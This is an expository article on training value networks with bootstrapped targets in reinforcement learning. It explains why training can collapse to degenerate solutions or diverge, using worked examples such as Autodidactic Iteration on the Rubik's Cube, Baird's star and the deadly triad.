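# Training value networks on their own predictions: why it collapses or diverges, and what prevents it

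## How a network learns values from its own estimates

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Many reinforcement learning methods use values, where the value of a situation is the total reward the program can expect from there onward. A program with accurate values can act well by comparing the situations its possible moves lead to. A table can hold one value per situation in a small problem, but in a large one, such as chess or the Rubik's Cube, a neural network called a value network estimates the values instead.

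A value network needs labels to train on, but for most problems nobody knows the correct values. The usual solution is to compute the labels with the network itself. The label for a situation is the reward for the next move plus the network's current estimate of the situation after that move. Researchers call this bootstrapping. It works often enough to have become standard, but it can fail in two ways. The estimates may settle on numbers that match their labels but don't help in choosing a move, or they may grow without limit.

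### A line of four states

A simple example has four squares in a row, numbered 0 to 3, with the goal at square 0. Each square is a state, and in each state the program has two actions, stepping left or right. A step right from square 3 hits a wall and leaves the program where it was. Every move brings a reward of −1 and the task ends at the goal, so taking the fewest moves gives the highest total reward. Murphy (2024) uses the same setup for shortest-path problems in general in *Reinforcement Learning*.

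A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. Under the policy "always step left", the program collects a total of −3 from square 3, −2 from square 2, −1 from square 1 and 0 from the goal. These totals are the policy's values, v(s). They are also the optimal values, because no other policy does better on this line. Where moves have random outcomes, the value is the average total over the possible outcomes. For puzzles it is often easier to use the cost-to-go J(s), which is the number of moves, or more generally the total cost, from state s to the goal. Here J is 0 at the goal and 1, 2 and 3 on squares 1, 2 and 3. Changing the sign turns costs into rewards, a conversion that *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) also uses. On this line, therefore, v(s) = −J(s), and a good state has a high v and a low J.

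Many methods also use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. The total becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, square 3 has the value −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. A discount below 1 keeps the total finite even if the task never ends, and it favours rewards that come soon. Murphy shows the second effect on a small grid similar to this line, where the only reward is 1 for entering the goal. With γ = 1 every state has the value 1, because the goal can always be reached eventually, so the values don't show which way to go. With γ = 0.9 the values fall to 0.9 and 0.81 as the distance grows, so they show the shortest route. A penalty for every move also favours shorter routes, even without a discount.

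### Value iteration with a table

The values of neighbouring states have to fit together. A state's optimal value equals the reward for the best move plus the discounted value of the state where that move leads:

v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here a ranges over the available actions and s′ is the next state. This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For the undiscounted cost-to-go on the line, J(s) is 1 plus the smaller of the two neighbours' J, and J(0) = 0. The zero at the goal is a boundary condition, which holds by definition and is not learned.

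Value iteration turns the equation into a procedure. Fill the table with any numbers, replace every entry by the right-hand side of the equation computed from the current table, and repeat. Starting from zeros, the line gives:

| Sweep | J(0) | J(1) | J(2) | J(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A fourth sweep leaves every value unchanged, which means the table has reached a fixed point of the update. The values are correct even though most of the updates used wrong entries, because each sweep spread correct values one state further from the goal.

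This must work whenever the discount γ is below 1, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the short proof. Suppose two tables differ by at most D in any state, and one sweep is applied to both. Each action's reward is the same in both cases, so its two totals differ only through the value of the next state, and the discount scales that difference down to at most γD. Taking the best action cannot widen the gap, because the largest entries of two lists never differ by more than the largest difference between corresponding entries. The tables therefore differ by at most γD after the sweep. An update that shrinks every distance by a constant factor is called a contraction.

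There can therefore be only one fixed point, because a sweep would have to leave two fixed points where they were and also bring them closer together, which is impossible. The largest error after k sweeps is at most γᵏ times the largest error at the start, regardless of the number of states. With γ = 0.9 this error at least halves every seven sweeps, and with γ = 0.99 every 69.

Puzzles seldom need a discount, however, and adding one can cause problems. Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, points out that a discount can change which policy is best, and can even give wandering forever a lower total cost than reaching the goal. With γ = 0.9, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 per move forever has a total cost of only 10, so it would look better than an exit that costs 12. Discounting also brings the costs-to-go of distant states closer together. For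 states 20 and 21 moves from the goal, they differ by 1 without a discount but by only about 0.12 with γ = 0.9, so an estimator must be much more accurate to tell the two states apart.

Without a discount, the contraction proof fails because multiplying D by γ = 1 doesn't shrink it. On the line, if squares 1 to 3 hold −100 in one table and −50 in another, one sweep turns these into −99 and −49, and the gap is still 50. Value iteration started from −100 still reaches the right answer, but its largest error falls by only 1 per sweep, and it needs 103 sweeps, compared with 26 from the same start when γ = 0.9.

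Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, gave a two-state example of this kind and then proved convergence with a different argument. They assume that the goal has zero cost and the program never leaves it, that some policy reaches the goal from every state, and that any policy that might never reach the goal has infinite cost from at least one state. Suppose a table J satisfies the Bellman equation and the program always takes the moves that achieve its minimum. After any number of moves from a state s, J(s) equals the cost so far plus J of the current state. If these moves could go on forever without reaching the goal, the cost so far would grow without bound from some starting state, which is impossible because the table's entries are finite. So the moves reach the goal, where J is 0, and J(s) is the true cost of the route. No other route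 has a lower cost, because the equation takes the minimum at every step. Hence exactly one table satisfies the equation, and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show that value iteration converges to it from any start, though with no guaranteed rate.

Without the condition about infinite cost, the Bellman equation can have many solutions. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) gives an example with a single state, which has an exit that costs b and a loop back to itself that costs nothing. The Bellman equation is then J = min(J, b), and every number up to b solves it. If b is 5, then 5, 0 and −1000 are all solutions, and value iteration that starts at any of them stays there.

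### Replacing the table with a network

The Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states, far too many for a table. A network v(s; w) instead computes a value from a description of the state, using far fewer weights w than there are states. Changing the weights to correct one state's value therefore changes the values of other states as well. This approach, called function approximation, is why a network can give a sensible value for a position that never came up in training, but it also means that the guarantees that hold for a table no longer apply.

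In ordinary supervised learning the labels stay put. A photograph with the label "cat" keeps that label however the weights change, and training reduces one fixed quantity, the average mismatch between outputs and labels. A value network's label is the bootstrapped target

y = r + γ v(s′; w)

and it contains the weights under training. The standard update moves the weights by a small step:

w ← w + α [ y − v(s; w) ] ∇v(s; w)

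The step size is α, the bracket is the gap between the target and the current estimate, and the gradient ∇v(s; w) is the direction in weight space that raises the estimate for s fastest. Up to a constant factor, differentiating the squared gap while treating y as a constant gives this update. A full derivative would have an extra term, −γ∇v(s′; w), because y also depends on the weights. The update leaves that term out, so it is called a semi-gradient update. When the target contains one real reward, it is also called TD(0), where TD stands for temporal difference.

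Suppose a network on the four-state line currently gives J(1) = 0.4, J(2) = 0.7 and J(3) = 0.9. The target for square 2 is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. A training step raises the estimate for square 2 toward 1.4, but through the shared weights it may also raise the estimate for square 1, say to 0.8. The target for square 2 then becomes 1.8, which is why Murphy describes the network as "chasing its own tail".

Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, write the training error as a function of two sets of weights, one that produces the targets and one that the update adjusts. With the target weights frozen, the problem is ordinary supervised regression. Semi-gradient training uses the current weights for both, so the error function changes at every step. The update is then generally not the gradient of any fixed function, so no quantity is guaranteed to decrease during training,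 and the weights can oscillate or diverge even without randomness in the data.

According to *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026), if the value function can be any smooth function and training covers every state, the fixed points of semi-gradient TD(0) are exactly the solutions of the Bellman equation, and for γ < 1 there is only one. Dropping the gradient through the target therefore doesn't change the solution in this setting, but training may not reach it. A real network can't represent every smooth function, so the result doesn't guarantee that its fixed points are correct either. Convergence proofs for networks exist for special cases. Settai and colleagues prove convergence for very wide two-layer networks, provided that added noise and a penalty on large weights pull the network toward its current targets more strongly than the targets shift in response. The noise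 and the penalty also bias the final values.

### Autodidactic Iteration

In principle, a program can avoid bootstrapping by playing until the task ends and using the total reward it received as a fixed label. This fails on the Rubik's Cube because random turns almost never solve it, so the program would have no endings to learn from. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with Autodidactic Iteration (ADI), which starts at the solved cube and works backwards with bootstrapped targets. ADI trains one network that outputs a value v and a policy, which gives a probability for each of the 12 possible moves (a quarter turn of any of the six faces in either direction).

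1. Start from the solved cube, make k random turns, and keep every cube along the way. Do this l times, which gives k × l training cubes. For each cube x, record its scramble depth D(x), the number of turns it took to produce it.
2. For every training cube, generate the 12 cubes that are one move away, its children, and run the current network on each.
3. Give each move a reward R of +1 if the child is the solved cube and −1 otherwise.
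4. Set the value target to the best total of reward and child value, maxₐ [ R(child) + v(child) ], and set the policy target to the move that achieved it.
5. Train the network on these targets, with squared error for the value and cross-entropy for the policy, a standard penalty for giving the right choice a low probability. Each cube's error has the weight 1/D(x), so that cubes near the solved state count for more, and the optimiser is RMSProp, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients.
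6. Compute the next round's targets with the new weights.

If a cube's best child is unsolved and the network gives that child a value of 0.3, the cube's value target is −1 + 0.3 = −0.7. For a cube one turn from the solution, the target is 1 plus the network's value for the solved cube.

ADI is thus value iteration with a network in place of the table and a fresh sample of cubes in place of the full sweep. *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Approximate Policy Iteration* (McAleer, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the same work, describes it as TD(0) with a policy that always takes the move that looks best. The target has no discount, so this is a shortest-path problem. If the solved cube ends the task with a value of 0, a cube d moves from the solution has a true value of 2 − d, so 1 at one move, 0 at two and −1 at three. A policy that never solves the cube collects −1 forever,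 as the argument for γ = 1 requires. The published formula, however, adds the network's own estimate for the solved cube, as it does for any other child, instead of fixing that value at 0.

The training run took 44 hours on a server with three graphics processors. The network trained on about 8 billion cubes, including repeats, over 2 million rounds, so training covered at most one in five billion of the cube's states. To solve a cube, McAleer and colleagues combined the trained network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sequences of moves and uses the network's outputs to choose which to extend. They tested this solver, DeepCube, on 640 cubes, each scrambled with 1,000 random turns. It solved all of them within the one-hour limit, with a median solution of 30 moves. Any cube can be solved in 26 quarter turns or fewer. On 100 easier cubes, each scrambled with 15 random turns, DeepCube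 found a shortest solution in 74% of cases. A conventional solver built on human knowledge of the cube's mathematics also solved all 640 cubes. It took under a second for each, while DeepCube's median was ten minutes, but DeepCube's solution was as short or shorter in 55% of cases.

These results are from 2018, and in 2019 the same group moved on to a successor that learns only the cost-to-go. They also measure the network and the search together. A search can recover from many wrong values, so a perfect score on the 640 cubes doesn't establish how accurate the values were. McAleer and colleagues also report that in their tests the algorithm sometimes converged to a degenerate solution and sometimes diverged.

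## Degenerate solutions: targets that wrong values can satisfy

A degenerate solution is a set of values that match their own targets, or nearly so, but are wrong or useless for choosing moves. Training stops there because the update has nothing left to correct. In divergence, by contrast, the values or weights grow without limit. When learning is merely slow, the values are also wrong, but their targets are more accurate. For instance, after two sweeps of value iteration on the four-square line, the table listed a cost-to-go of 2 for square 3, but the target for the next sweep was already the correct value, 3.

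The training error can't distinguish a degenerate solution from a correct one, because it only compares the network with labels that the network itself produced. Independent measures can reveal the difference. *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ADI's successor DeepCubeA, tracked two such measures during training: how many cubes a simple search solved using the network, and how close the network's estimates came to the distances from an exact solver. The curves show ordinary slow learning, with the estimates improving first for cubes a few turns from the solution and later for more heavily scrambled ones.

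### A target that does not fix the solved state

ADI's published value target, maxₐ [ R(child) + v(child) ], leaves the solved cube's own value free.

Suppose the network gives the solved cube some value c, and gives every cube at distance d from the solution the value c + 2 − d. These values satisfy the equation for every c:

- A cube one turn away earns 1 + c by moving to the solved cube. Any other move leads to a cube two turns away and earns −1 + c. The target is therefore c + 1, which matches.
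- A cube at distance d of 2 or more has a child at distance d − 1, which gives −1 + c + 2 − (d − 1) = c + 2 − d. No other child gives more.
- The solved cube has 12 children, all one turn away, and each gives −1 + c + 1 = c.

The true values have c = 0, but a network with c = 1000 also has zero training error.

The cause is a loop with zero total reward, since leaving the solved cube gives −1 and returning to it gives +1. Bertsekas and Yu's single-state example has the same kind of loop. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2016) analyzes that state with a loop of any reward. The Bellman equation has one solution if the loop's reward is negative and no finite solution if it is positive. ADI's loop, at zero, is on the boundary between these cases.

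Training on the solved cube doesn't remove the ambiguity. Scrambles sometimes return to it, since the second random turn undoes the first one time in twelve, but its target is then −1 plus the value of a neighbouring cube, which any c satisfies. A value set from outside the equation does remove the ambiguity. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) proves a result of this kind for tasks written in a formal logic: without a discount, the true values are the equation's only solution if and only if the solution is zero in every group of states that the program can never leave and where it has failed the task.

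### The same target on the four-square line

The line of squares 0 to 3 shows what repeated updates do with such a target. The rewards are ADI's, and the only move from square 0 is a step right, just as every turn of a solved cube unsolves it. Starting from zeros, the sweeps give:

| Sweep | v(0) | v(1) | v(2) | v(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
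| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The table alternates between these two rows forever. Each sweep sets v(0) to v(1) − 1 and v(1) to v(0) + 1, so the starting values, shifted by 1, pass back and forth between the two squares, and no correct value ever enters.

Network training takes smaller steps than this. If each sweep moves every value only halfway to its target, the alternation dies out and the table settles at (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5), the solution with c = −0.5. Starting from 10 everywhere leads to c = 9.5 instead. The starting values therefore determine c, and a network's starting values come from its random initial weights.

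With v(0) fixed at zero, the values of the other three squares go from (0, 0, 0) to (1, −1, −1), then (1, 0, −2), then (1, 0, −1), which is correct and no longer changes. A discount also gives a single solution, but a different one. With γ = 0.9 and v(0) not fixed, v(0) is −1/(1 + γ), about −0.53, which is the value of stepping out of the goal and back in forever.

The +1 for reaching the goal matters a great deal here. In the pure cost form, the last move costs 1 like any other. If square 0 gets the same update as the rest, a table of zeros becomes all ones after one sweep, all twos after the next, and so on, so the values diverge even without function approximation. No finite table can satisfy this equation, because the smallest entry would have to be 1 larger than one of its neighbours. Starting from the correct values doesn't help. The table (0, 1, 2, 3) becomes (2, 1, 2, 3) and then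 (2, 3, 2, 3), at which point squares 0 and 2 look equally good from square 1.

DeepCubeA uses the pure cost form without a discount, so it needs the boundary condition. Agostinelli and colleagues set the output of the network that supplies the targets to 0 at the goal state, and did the same in their search. They later compared the network with exact distances on 100,000 cubes scrambled with 1 to 30 turns. It overestimated the distance by more than one move in only 2.6% of cases, so its values had not drifted upward. But they had also dropped the policy output and changed when the targets update, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the goal's value.

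### What a wrong level does to the choice of moves

Adding the same constant to every value doesn't change which move looks best. On square 2, if the goal has value c, stepping left gives −1 + (c + 1) = c and stepping right gives −1 + (c − 1) = c − 2, so left scores 2 higher for any c. The policy targets in ADI come from the same comparison, so they are still correct.

The search is more sensitive. For each move, ADI's tree search stores the largest value found beyond it, starting from 0, and it favors moves with a high stored value plus a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. The correct value, 2 − d, is negative for every cube more than two turns from the solution. Taken literally, the rule McAleer and colleagues published never records a negative value, because the maximum stays at 0, so a network with perfect values would give the search almost no guidance until it was next to the solution.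 With c = 30, every cube would have a positive value, which the search would record. Moves already tried would then score far higher than untried ones, which would still be at 0, and the search would tend to stay on the first paths it explored.

The equation does not fix c, so errors in the estimates can move it during training, and taking a maximum over noisy estimates pushes it upward on average. Continued changes in c can also damage the policy, because ADI's value and policy outputs share most of their layers and train on the sum of two losses. A policy that guesses evenly among the 12 moves has a cross-entropy of ln 12, about 2.5, while a value error of 10 adds 100 to the loss. The gradient passed back to the shared layers from the value output is twice the error, or 20 here, whereas the cross-entropy's gradient on any one policy output is at most 1. RMSProp scales the two gradients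 down together, so the policy loss contributes only a small part of each step.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the value loss dominates in a shared network, the shared layers may work well for predicting values but poorly for choosing actions. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* suggests PopArt, which rescales the value targets so that fixed weights on the value and policy losses keep working as the size of the targets changes.

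### A replication that diverged

Lapan (2020) re-implemented ADI for the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* and got results very different from the published ones. He writes that the ADI paper gave neither its training settings nor the depth of its scrambles, so he tried many values of both. Training was very unstable. Even with a small learning rate and large batches, it eventually diverged, with the value loss growing exponentially. He concluded that the method uses the wrong value objective. The third edition (Lapan, 2024) reports the same instability and shows it in runs on the smaller 2×2 cube.

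The missing boundary condition fits his diagnosis but can't produce exponential growth alone. In a table, a steady push on c raises the values by about the same amount each round, so the gap between outputs and targets stays roughly constant. Exponential growth needs shared weights, through which correcting an estimate moves its target even further away. Leaving the solved cube's value unfixed makes that easier, because a step that raises the values of the cubes next to it can also raise its own value, which raises their targets. Divergence isn't inevitable, though, since McAleer and colleagues used the same formula and saw none in any test once they gave cubes near the solution more weight in the loss.

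It is uncertain whether these shifted values are the degenerate solution that McAleer and colleagues saw. They mention it in one sentence without describing it, so the link is an inference from their equations, and their code may have treated the solved cube differently from the formula. A network that gives every cube the same value k is not a solution, because its targets would be k + 1 for cubes one move from solved and k − 1 for all others. Other possible explanations include a loss of rank, in which the network's internal features collapse until it can hardly tell states apart.

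### Shared values and the worst policy

Fixing the goal's value removes the shifted solutions, but a network can still settle on bad values because its states share weights. The problem arises when training alternates between fitting values to the current policy and switching to the moves those values favour. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives small examples in which this procedure ends at the worst policy available.

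In one of them, the program starts in state A and chooses once between left and right. Going left takes it through B and D, with rewards 0, +1 and −1, for a total of 0. Going right takes it through C and E, with rewards 0, −1 and +3, for a total of 2, so right is better. The true values are 0 for B, −1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E. The approximation gives B and E one shared value, and C and D another.

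Suppose the current policy goes right. It visits C and E but never B or D, so the fit depends only on C and E. It sets the C–D number to 2 and the B–E number to 3, and both are exactly right for the states visited. At A, however, left now seems to lead to a state worth 3 and right to one worth 2, so the policy switches to left. The program then visits B and D, and the fit changes to match them:

| Policy during the fit | Value of B and E | Value of C and D | Move that looks better at A |
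|---|---|---|---|
| right | 3 | 2 | left |
| left | 0 | −1 | left |

The fitted values now favor the left policy that produced them. They are right for every state that policy visits and wrong only for C and E, which it never visits. Mixing the two moves doesn't help. If the policy goes right with probability ρ, the fit gives B the value 3ρ and C the value 3ρ − 1, so left always looks better by 1.

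Reordering the rewards produces the other failures, though the right path is still worth 2 and the left path 0. If the left path gives −1 and then +1 after its first step, the right policy's values favor going left and the left policy's values favor going right, so the procedure switches between the two policies forever. If instead the left path keeps its original order and the right path gives +3 and then −1, each policy looks best under its own values, so there are two fixed points and the starting policy determines which one training reaches.

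None of this requires bootstrapping, because the fit uses the true totals. Young and Sutton prove that in these examples approximate value iteration, which does bootstrap, has the same fixed points. They also ran three learning algorithms on each example, 30 times each. One was Q-learning, which learns a value for every action and uses the highest estimated value among the next actions in its target. The other two trained a policy alongside a value estimate. In the worst-case example, all three consistently ended at the left policy. Q-learning moved toward the right policy at first, then moved away from it as its values became more accurate.

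A neural network might avoid the problem by giving each state its own value. A small Q-learning network with four hidden units reached good policies on all three problems, although slowly on the worst case. With two hidden units, the network couldn't separate all the states. On the worst case it usually ended at the inferior policy, but in 7 of 30 runs the two moves got nearly equal values and the policy kept switching. On the problem with two fixed points, many runs approached the inferior one first, but all eventually left it for the better policy.

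These networks are tiny, whereas many networks in use have more capacity than their tasks need. Young and Sutton point out that Atari games take up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while the networks that play them can hold a thousand times as much. The Rubik's Cube, however, has far too many states for a network to store a separate value for each. ADI does differ from the examples in that its training cubes come from random scrambles and not from the current policy. The distribution of training states therefore doesn't change with the policy, and Young and Sutton suggest that a fixed distribution may reduce the problem.

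Later work shows that the problem remains. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (2025) analyses Q-learning with a linear formula in place of a network and a fixed distribution of training data. The projected Bellman equation can then have no solution, or it can have several, and training can converge to one whose policy is worse than the others'. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) gives an example with a single weight in which Q-learning fails on data from a fixed policy, either because the equation has no solution or because the updates move away from the solution.

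Sudden switches between actions are part of the difficulty. Many programs follow an ε-greedy policy, which takes the best-looking action except for a small fraction ε of random ones. A tiny change in the values can change which action such a policy favors. The 2025 analysis includes a case with one state, two actions with rewards of 0.5 and 0.48, and one weight. Depending only on ε, this case has no solution, exactly one, or several. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) describes two results for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the program takes next. With an ε-greedy policy, SARSA can keep switching and never converge. With a linear formula, it converges to a single fixed point if the policy responds smoothly, and weakly enough, to changes in the values.

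A smooth policy is guaranteed to stop switching, but it may still be bad. In the worst-case example, left looks better by 1 for every mixture of the two moves, so a smooth policy also chooses left more often. One method avoids this problem by adjusting the policy directly, using the total rewards of complete attempts instead of learned values. The best policy that the network can represent is then always a fixed point. This method can't be used for the Rubik's Cube, though, because a new policy almost never completes an attempt.

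## Divergence: when each update pushes the targets further away

In Lapan's replication of ADI, the value loss grew exponentially, as each round of training left the network further from its targets than the last. Such growth can occur in a problem with only two states and one weight, which Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) published in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* as a warning about combining value iteration with formulas that have fewer weights than states.

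### Two states and one weight

State 1 leads to state 2, which always leads back to itself. No move brings a reward, so the true value of both states is 0. A formula with a single weight w estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w, so it matches the true values exactly when w = 0.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and w = 1, so the estimates are 1 and 2. The target for state 1 is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so training there raises w. If w rises to 1.1, the estimate for state 1 rises by 0.1, but its target rises by almost 0.2 because it depends on the estimate for state 2, which is 2w. The gap between estimate and target grows from 0.98 to about 1.08. Training at state 2 lowers w, since the estimate there is 2 and the target is 1.98, but only slightly because the gap is so small.

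Which effect wins depends on how often training samples each state. The semi-gradient update changes w by the step size α times the gap times the gradient:

- At state 1 the gap is 2γw − w and the gradient is 1, so w changes by α(2γ − 1)w.
- At state 2 the gap is 2γw − 2w and the gradient is 2, so w changes by −4α(1 − γ)w.

If a share d₁ of the samples comes from state 1 and a share d₂ from state 2, the average change per update is

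Δw = α [ d₁(2γ − 1) − 4d₂(1 − γ) ] w

When the bracket is negative, small steps shrink w toward 0. When it is positive, each update moves w away from 0 by an amount proportional to its current size, so w grows exponentially. A smaller α slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

With equal shares the bracket is (6γ − 5)/2, which is positive for every γ above 5/6. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, w grows by 4.7% per update and is about 100 times as large after 100 updates. More samples of state 2 can prevent this. Setting the bracket to zero shows that the ratio d₂/d₁ must exceed (2γ − 1) / (4(1 − γ)):

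| γ | Samples of state 2 per sample of state 1 must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5/6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 24.5 |
| 0.999 | 249.5 |

A program that follows the moves of this problem passes through state 1 once and then stays in state 2, so it collects many more samples of state 2. A discount of γ can be read as a chance of 1 − γ that the run ends after each move. Then a run with γ = 0.99 visits state 2 an average of 99 times, and training converges.

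If the program instead returns to state 1 after every 20 moves, and still computes a bootstrapped target for the last move, it collects only 19 samples of state 2 per run. The bracket is then positive and w diverges, even though every sample comes from a move the program made.

The problem is otherwise simple, with no noise, a formula that can represent the right answer, and only one fixed point, w = 0. For the same γ and formula, the sampling proportions alone determine whether training moves toward that fixed point or away from it.

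### The three parts of the deadly triad

The combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training is called the deadly triad. The term comes from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, and van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) took it up in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. Training is off-policy when states come up in different proportions from those the evaluated policy would produce. The two-state example has all three elements, and removing any one of them makes it converge.

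- Without function approximation, a table holds v(1) and v(2) separately. Each update of state 2 multiplies v(2) by 1 − α(1 − γ), so it shrinks to 0, and v(1) follows it. The sampling proportions affect only the speed, provided that both states keep coming up.
- Without bootstrapping, the target for each state is the total reward that actually follows, which is 0. The average change in w is then −α(d₁ + 4d₂)w, which shrinks w whatever the proportions.
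- Without off-policy training, state 2 comes up often enough to outweigh state 1.

Function approximation and bootstrapping are hard to avoid in large problems, but off-policy training is more often a choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives several reasons for training off-policy, including reusing data collected under an older policy and exploring with one policy while learning the values of another.

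Off-policy training is sometimes unavoidable with the available data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes a method that economists use to infer people's preferences from records of their decisions. The method requires the values of a policy that always takes one reference action, but the people in the records also took other actions, so states appear in the data in different proportions than they would under that policy.

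ADI has all three parts as well, because its training cubes come from random scrambles and not from its policy.

No set of sampling proportions is safe for every problem. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) prove this by constructing, for any proportions chosen in advance, a problem with all costs zero and a formula with one weight on which TD(0) diverges. The proportions therefore have to fit the way the policy moves between states.

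### Baird's star

The two-state formula has fewer weights than states, but divergence doesn't require this shortage. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives an example with six states arranged in a star. States 1 to 5 each lead to state 6, state 6 leads to itself, and all rewards are zero. The formula has one weight for each state and a seventh weight, w₀, that all of them share. States 1 to 5 have the value w₀ + 2wᵢ, and state 6 has the value 2w₀ + w₆. This formula can represent any set of values for the six states.

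Training samples all six moves equally often. Suppose state 6 has a high value and the others have low ones. The five outer states then have targets above their estimates, so their updates raise w₀. Only the update for state 6 lowers it, and only weakly when γ is near 1. Rawat attributes the divergence to this imbalance of five upward updates to one downward update.

But the count doesn't fully explain the divergence. If every state had the value w₀ + wᵢ, there would still be five pushes against one, yet an analysis of the average update shows that training would converge for every γ below 1. With Baird's weights, it diverges once γ is above 14/15. As in the two-state example, the shared weight counts twice as much in the value of the state that supplies the targets as in the values of the states updated toward them.

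A policy that follows the star's moves would spend nearly all its time in state 6, where the downward push comes from.

### Why a policy's own proportions are safe for linear formulas

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also prove that TD(0) converges with probability one to the same solution from any starting weights, provided three conditions hold. First, the program follows a fixed policy along one endless run in which every state keeps recurring. Second, the formula is linear, meaning that each value is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. Third, the step sizes shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The same kind of proof covers undiscounted tasks that end, such as puzzles.

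The proof treats each round of training as two steps. The first computes targets by applying the Bellman equation for the fixed policy to the current values. The second fits the formula to those targets as closely as possible. Real training moves only part of the way to the best fit each time, but it still converges if the two full steps together form a contraction.

In both steps, the proof measures the distance between two sets of values as the root mean square of their differences, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run.

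The rewards cancel in the Bellman step, so the new difference at a state is γ times the average difference over the states that can come next. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the new squared difference is at most γ² times the average squared difference over those next states. When we average this over all states in the policy's long-run proportions, the next states are also in those proportions, because one move leaves them unchanged. The mean squared difference therefore falls to at most γ² times what it was, and the distance to at most γ times.

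The values that a linear formula can represent form a flat space, such as a line or a plane. A least-squares fit moves each set of targets to the nearest point in that space. This never pushes two sets of targets further apart, just as a stick's shadow under a light directly overhead is never longer than the stick. The fit measures distance by weighting each state by how often training samples it. If the samples come from running the policy itself, the fit and the Bellman step use the same measure of distance, and together they shrink every distance to at most γ times its previous size.

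When off-policy samples don't match the policy's long-run state proportions, a Bellman step can move the values further from the true ones. Suppose the two states in the example are sampled equally often and start at the values 1 and 2. Their root-mean-square distance from the true values, which are both 0, is 1.58. The Bellman step turns both values into 1.98, which raises the distance to 1.98 because state 1, which counts for half, takes on the high value of state 2. The best fit of the form w and 2w to these targets has w = 1.19, which is worse than the starting w = 1. In the policy's own long-run proportions, nearly all the weight is on state 2, whose error falls from 2 to 1.98, so the distance shrinks.

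Training can converge to inaccurate values. It finds the true values if the formula can represent them. Otherwise, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that the error of TD(0) is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve, or 100 times at γ = 0.99. They also report a tighter bound of 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 7 times at the same γ.

### On-policy training can fail too

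Rawat writes that divergence requires every part of the triad. This is true when the value function is linear and the policy is fixed, because the theorem rules out on-policy divergence in that case. It is not true when the value function is nonlinear or the policy changes during training.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy construct a counterexample in which a nonlinear formula computes the values of three states. All costs are zero, and the policy is fixed and spends a third of its time in each state. Training is on-policy because it samples the states in those proportions. The values of the three states can be plotted as a point in space, with the correct values at the origin. The formula has one weight, and as the weight increases, the point spirals outward around the origin.

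The Bellman step always pulls the point toward the origin, but it also rotates it, because each state's new value mixes in the values of other states. The nearest part of the spiral is then further out than where the step began, so training raises the weight. The next step rotates the point again, and the values grow without limit. This couldn't happen on a flat space, but the nearest point on a curve can be further from the origin than the point the Bellman step produced. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call their formula somewhat contrived and leave open whether the same can happen with ordinary neural networks.

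The policy in that example is fixed. In ADI and Q-learning, the program always takes the move that looks best under the current values, so the policy changes as the values are updated. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy state that their proof doesn't cover such greedy policies unless the policy eventually stops changing.

*The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (Fairbank and Alonso, 2012) gives an example of divergence. A program starts at position 0 on a line and makes two moves of any length in either direction. It receives a penalty of ka² for a move of length a and a final penalty equal to the square of its end position, so the best policy is to stay at 0. For each step, the value formula is a fixed downward curve, plus a learned slope times the position, plus a learned constant. The greedy policy stays at 0 if the slopes for both steps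 are 0, and otherwise it moves.

They first analyse value-gradient learning, which trains the slope of the value formula to match the slope of its targets, and for which they could write the average update of the two slopes exactly. They then made each slope a combination of two other weights, p₁ and p₂, for instance 10p₁ + p₂ and −p₁ − p₂. These combinations can still produce any pair of slopes, but training p₁ and p₂ makes them grow without limit. Their equations also imply that training the two slopes directly would converge. As in Baird's star, whether training diverges depends on how the weights are shared, even though the formula can represent the same values either way.

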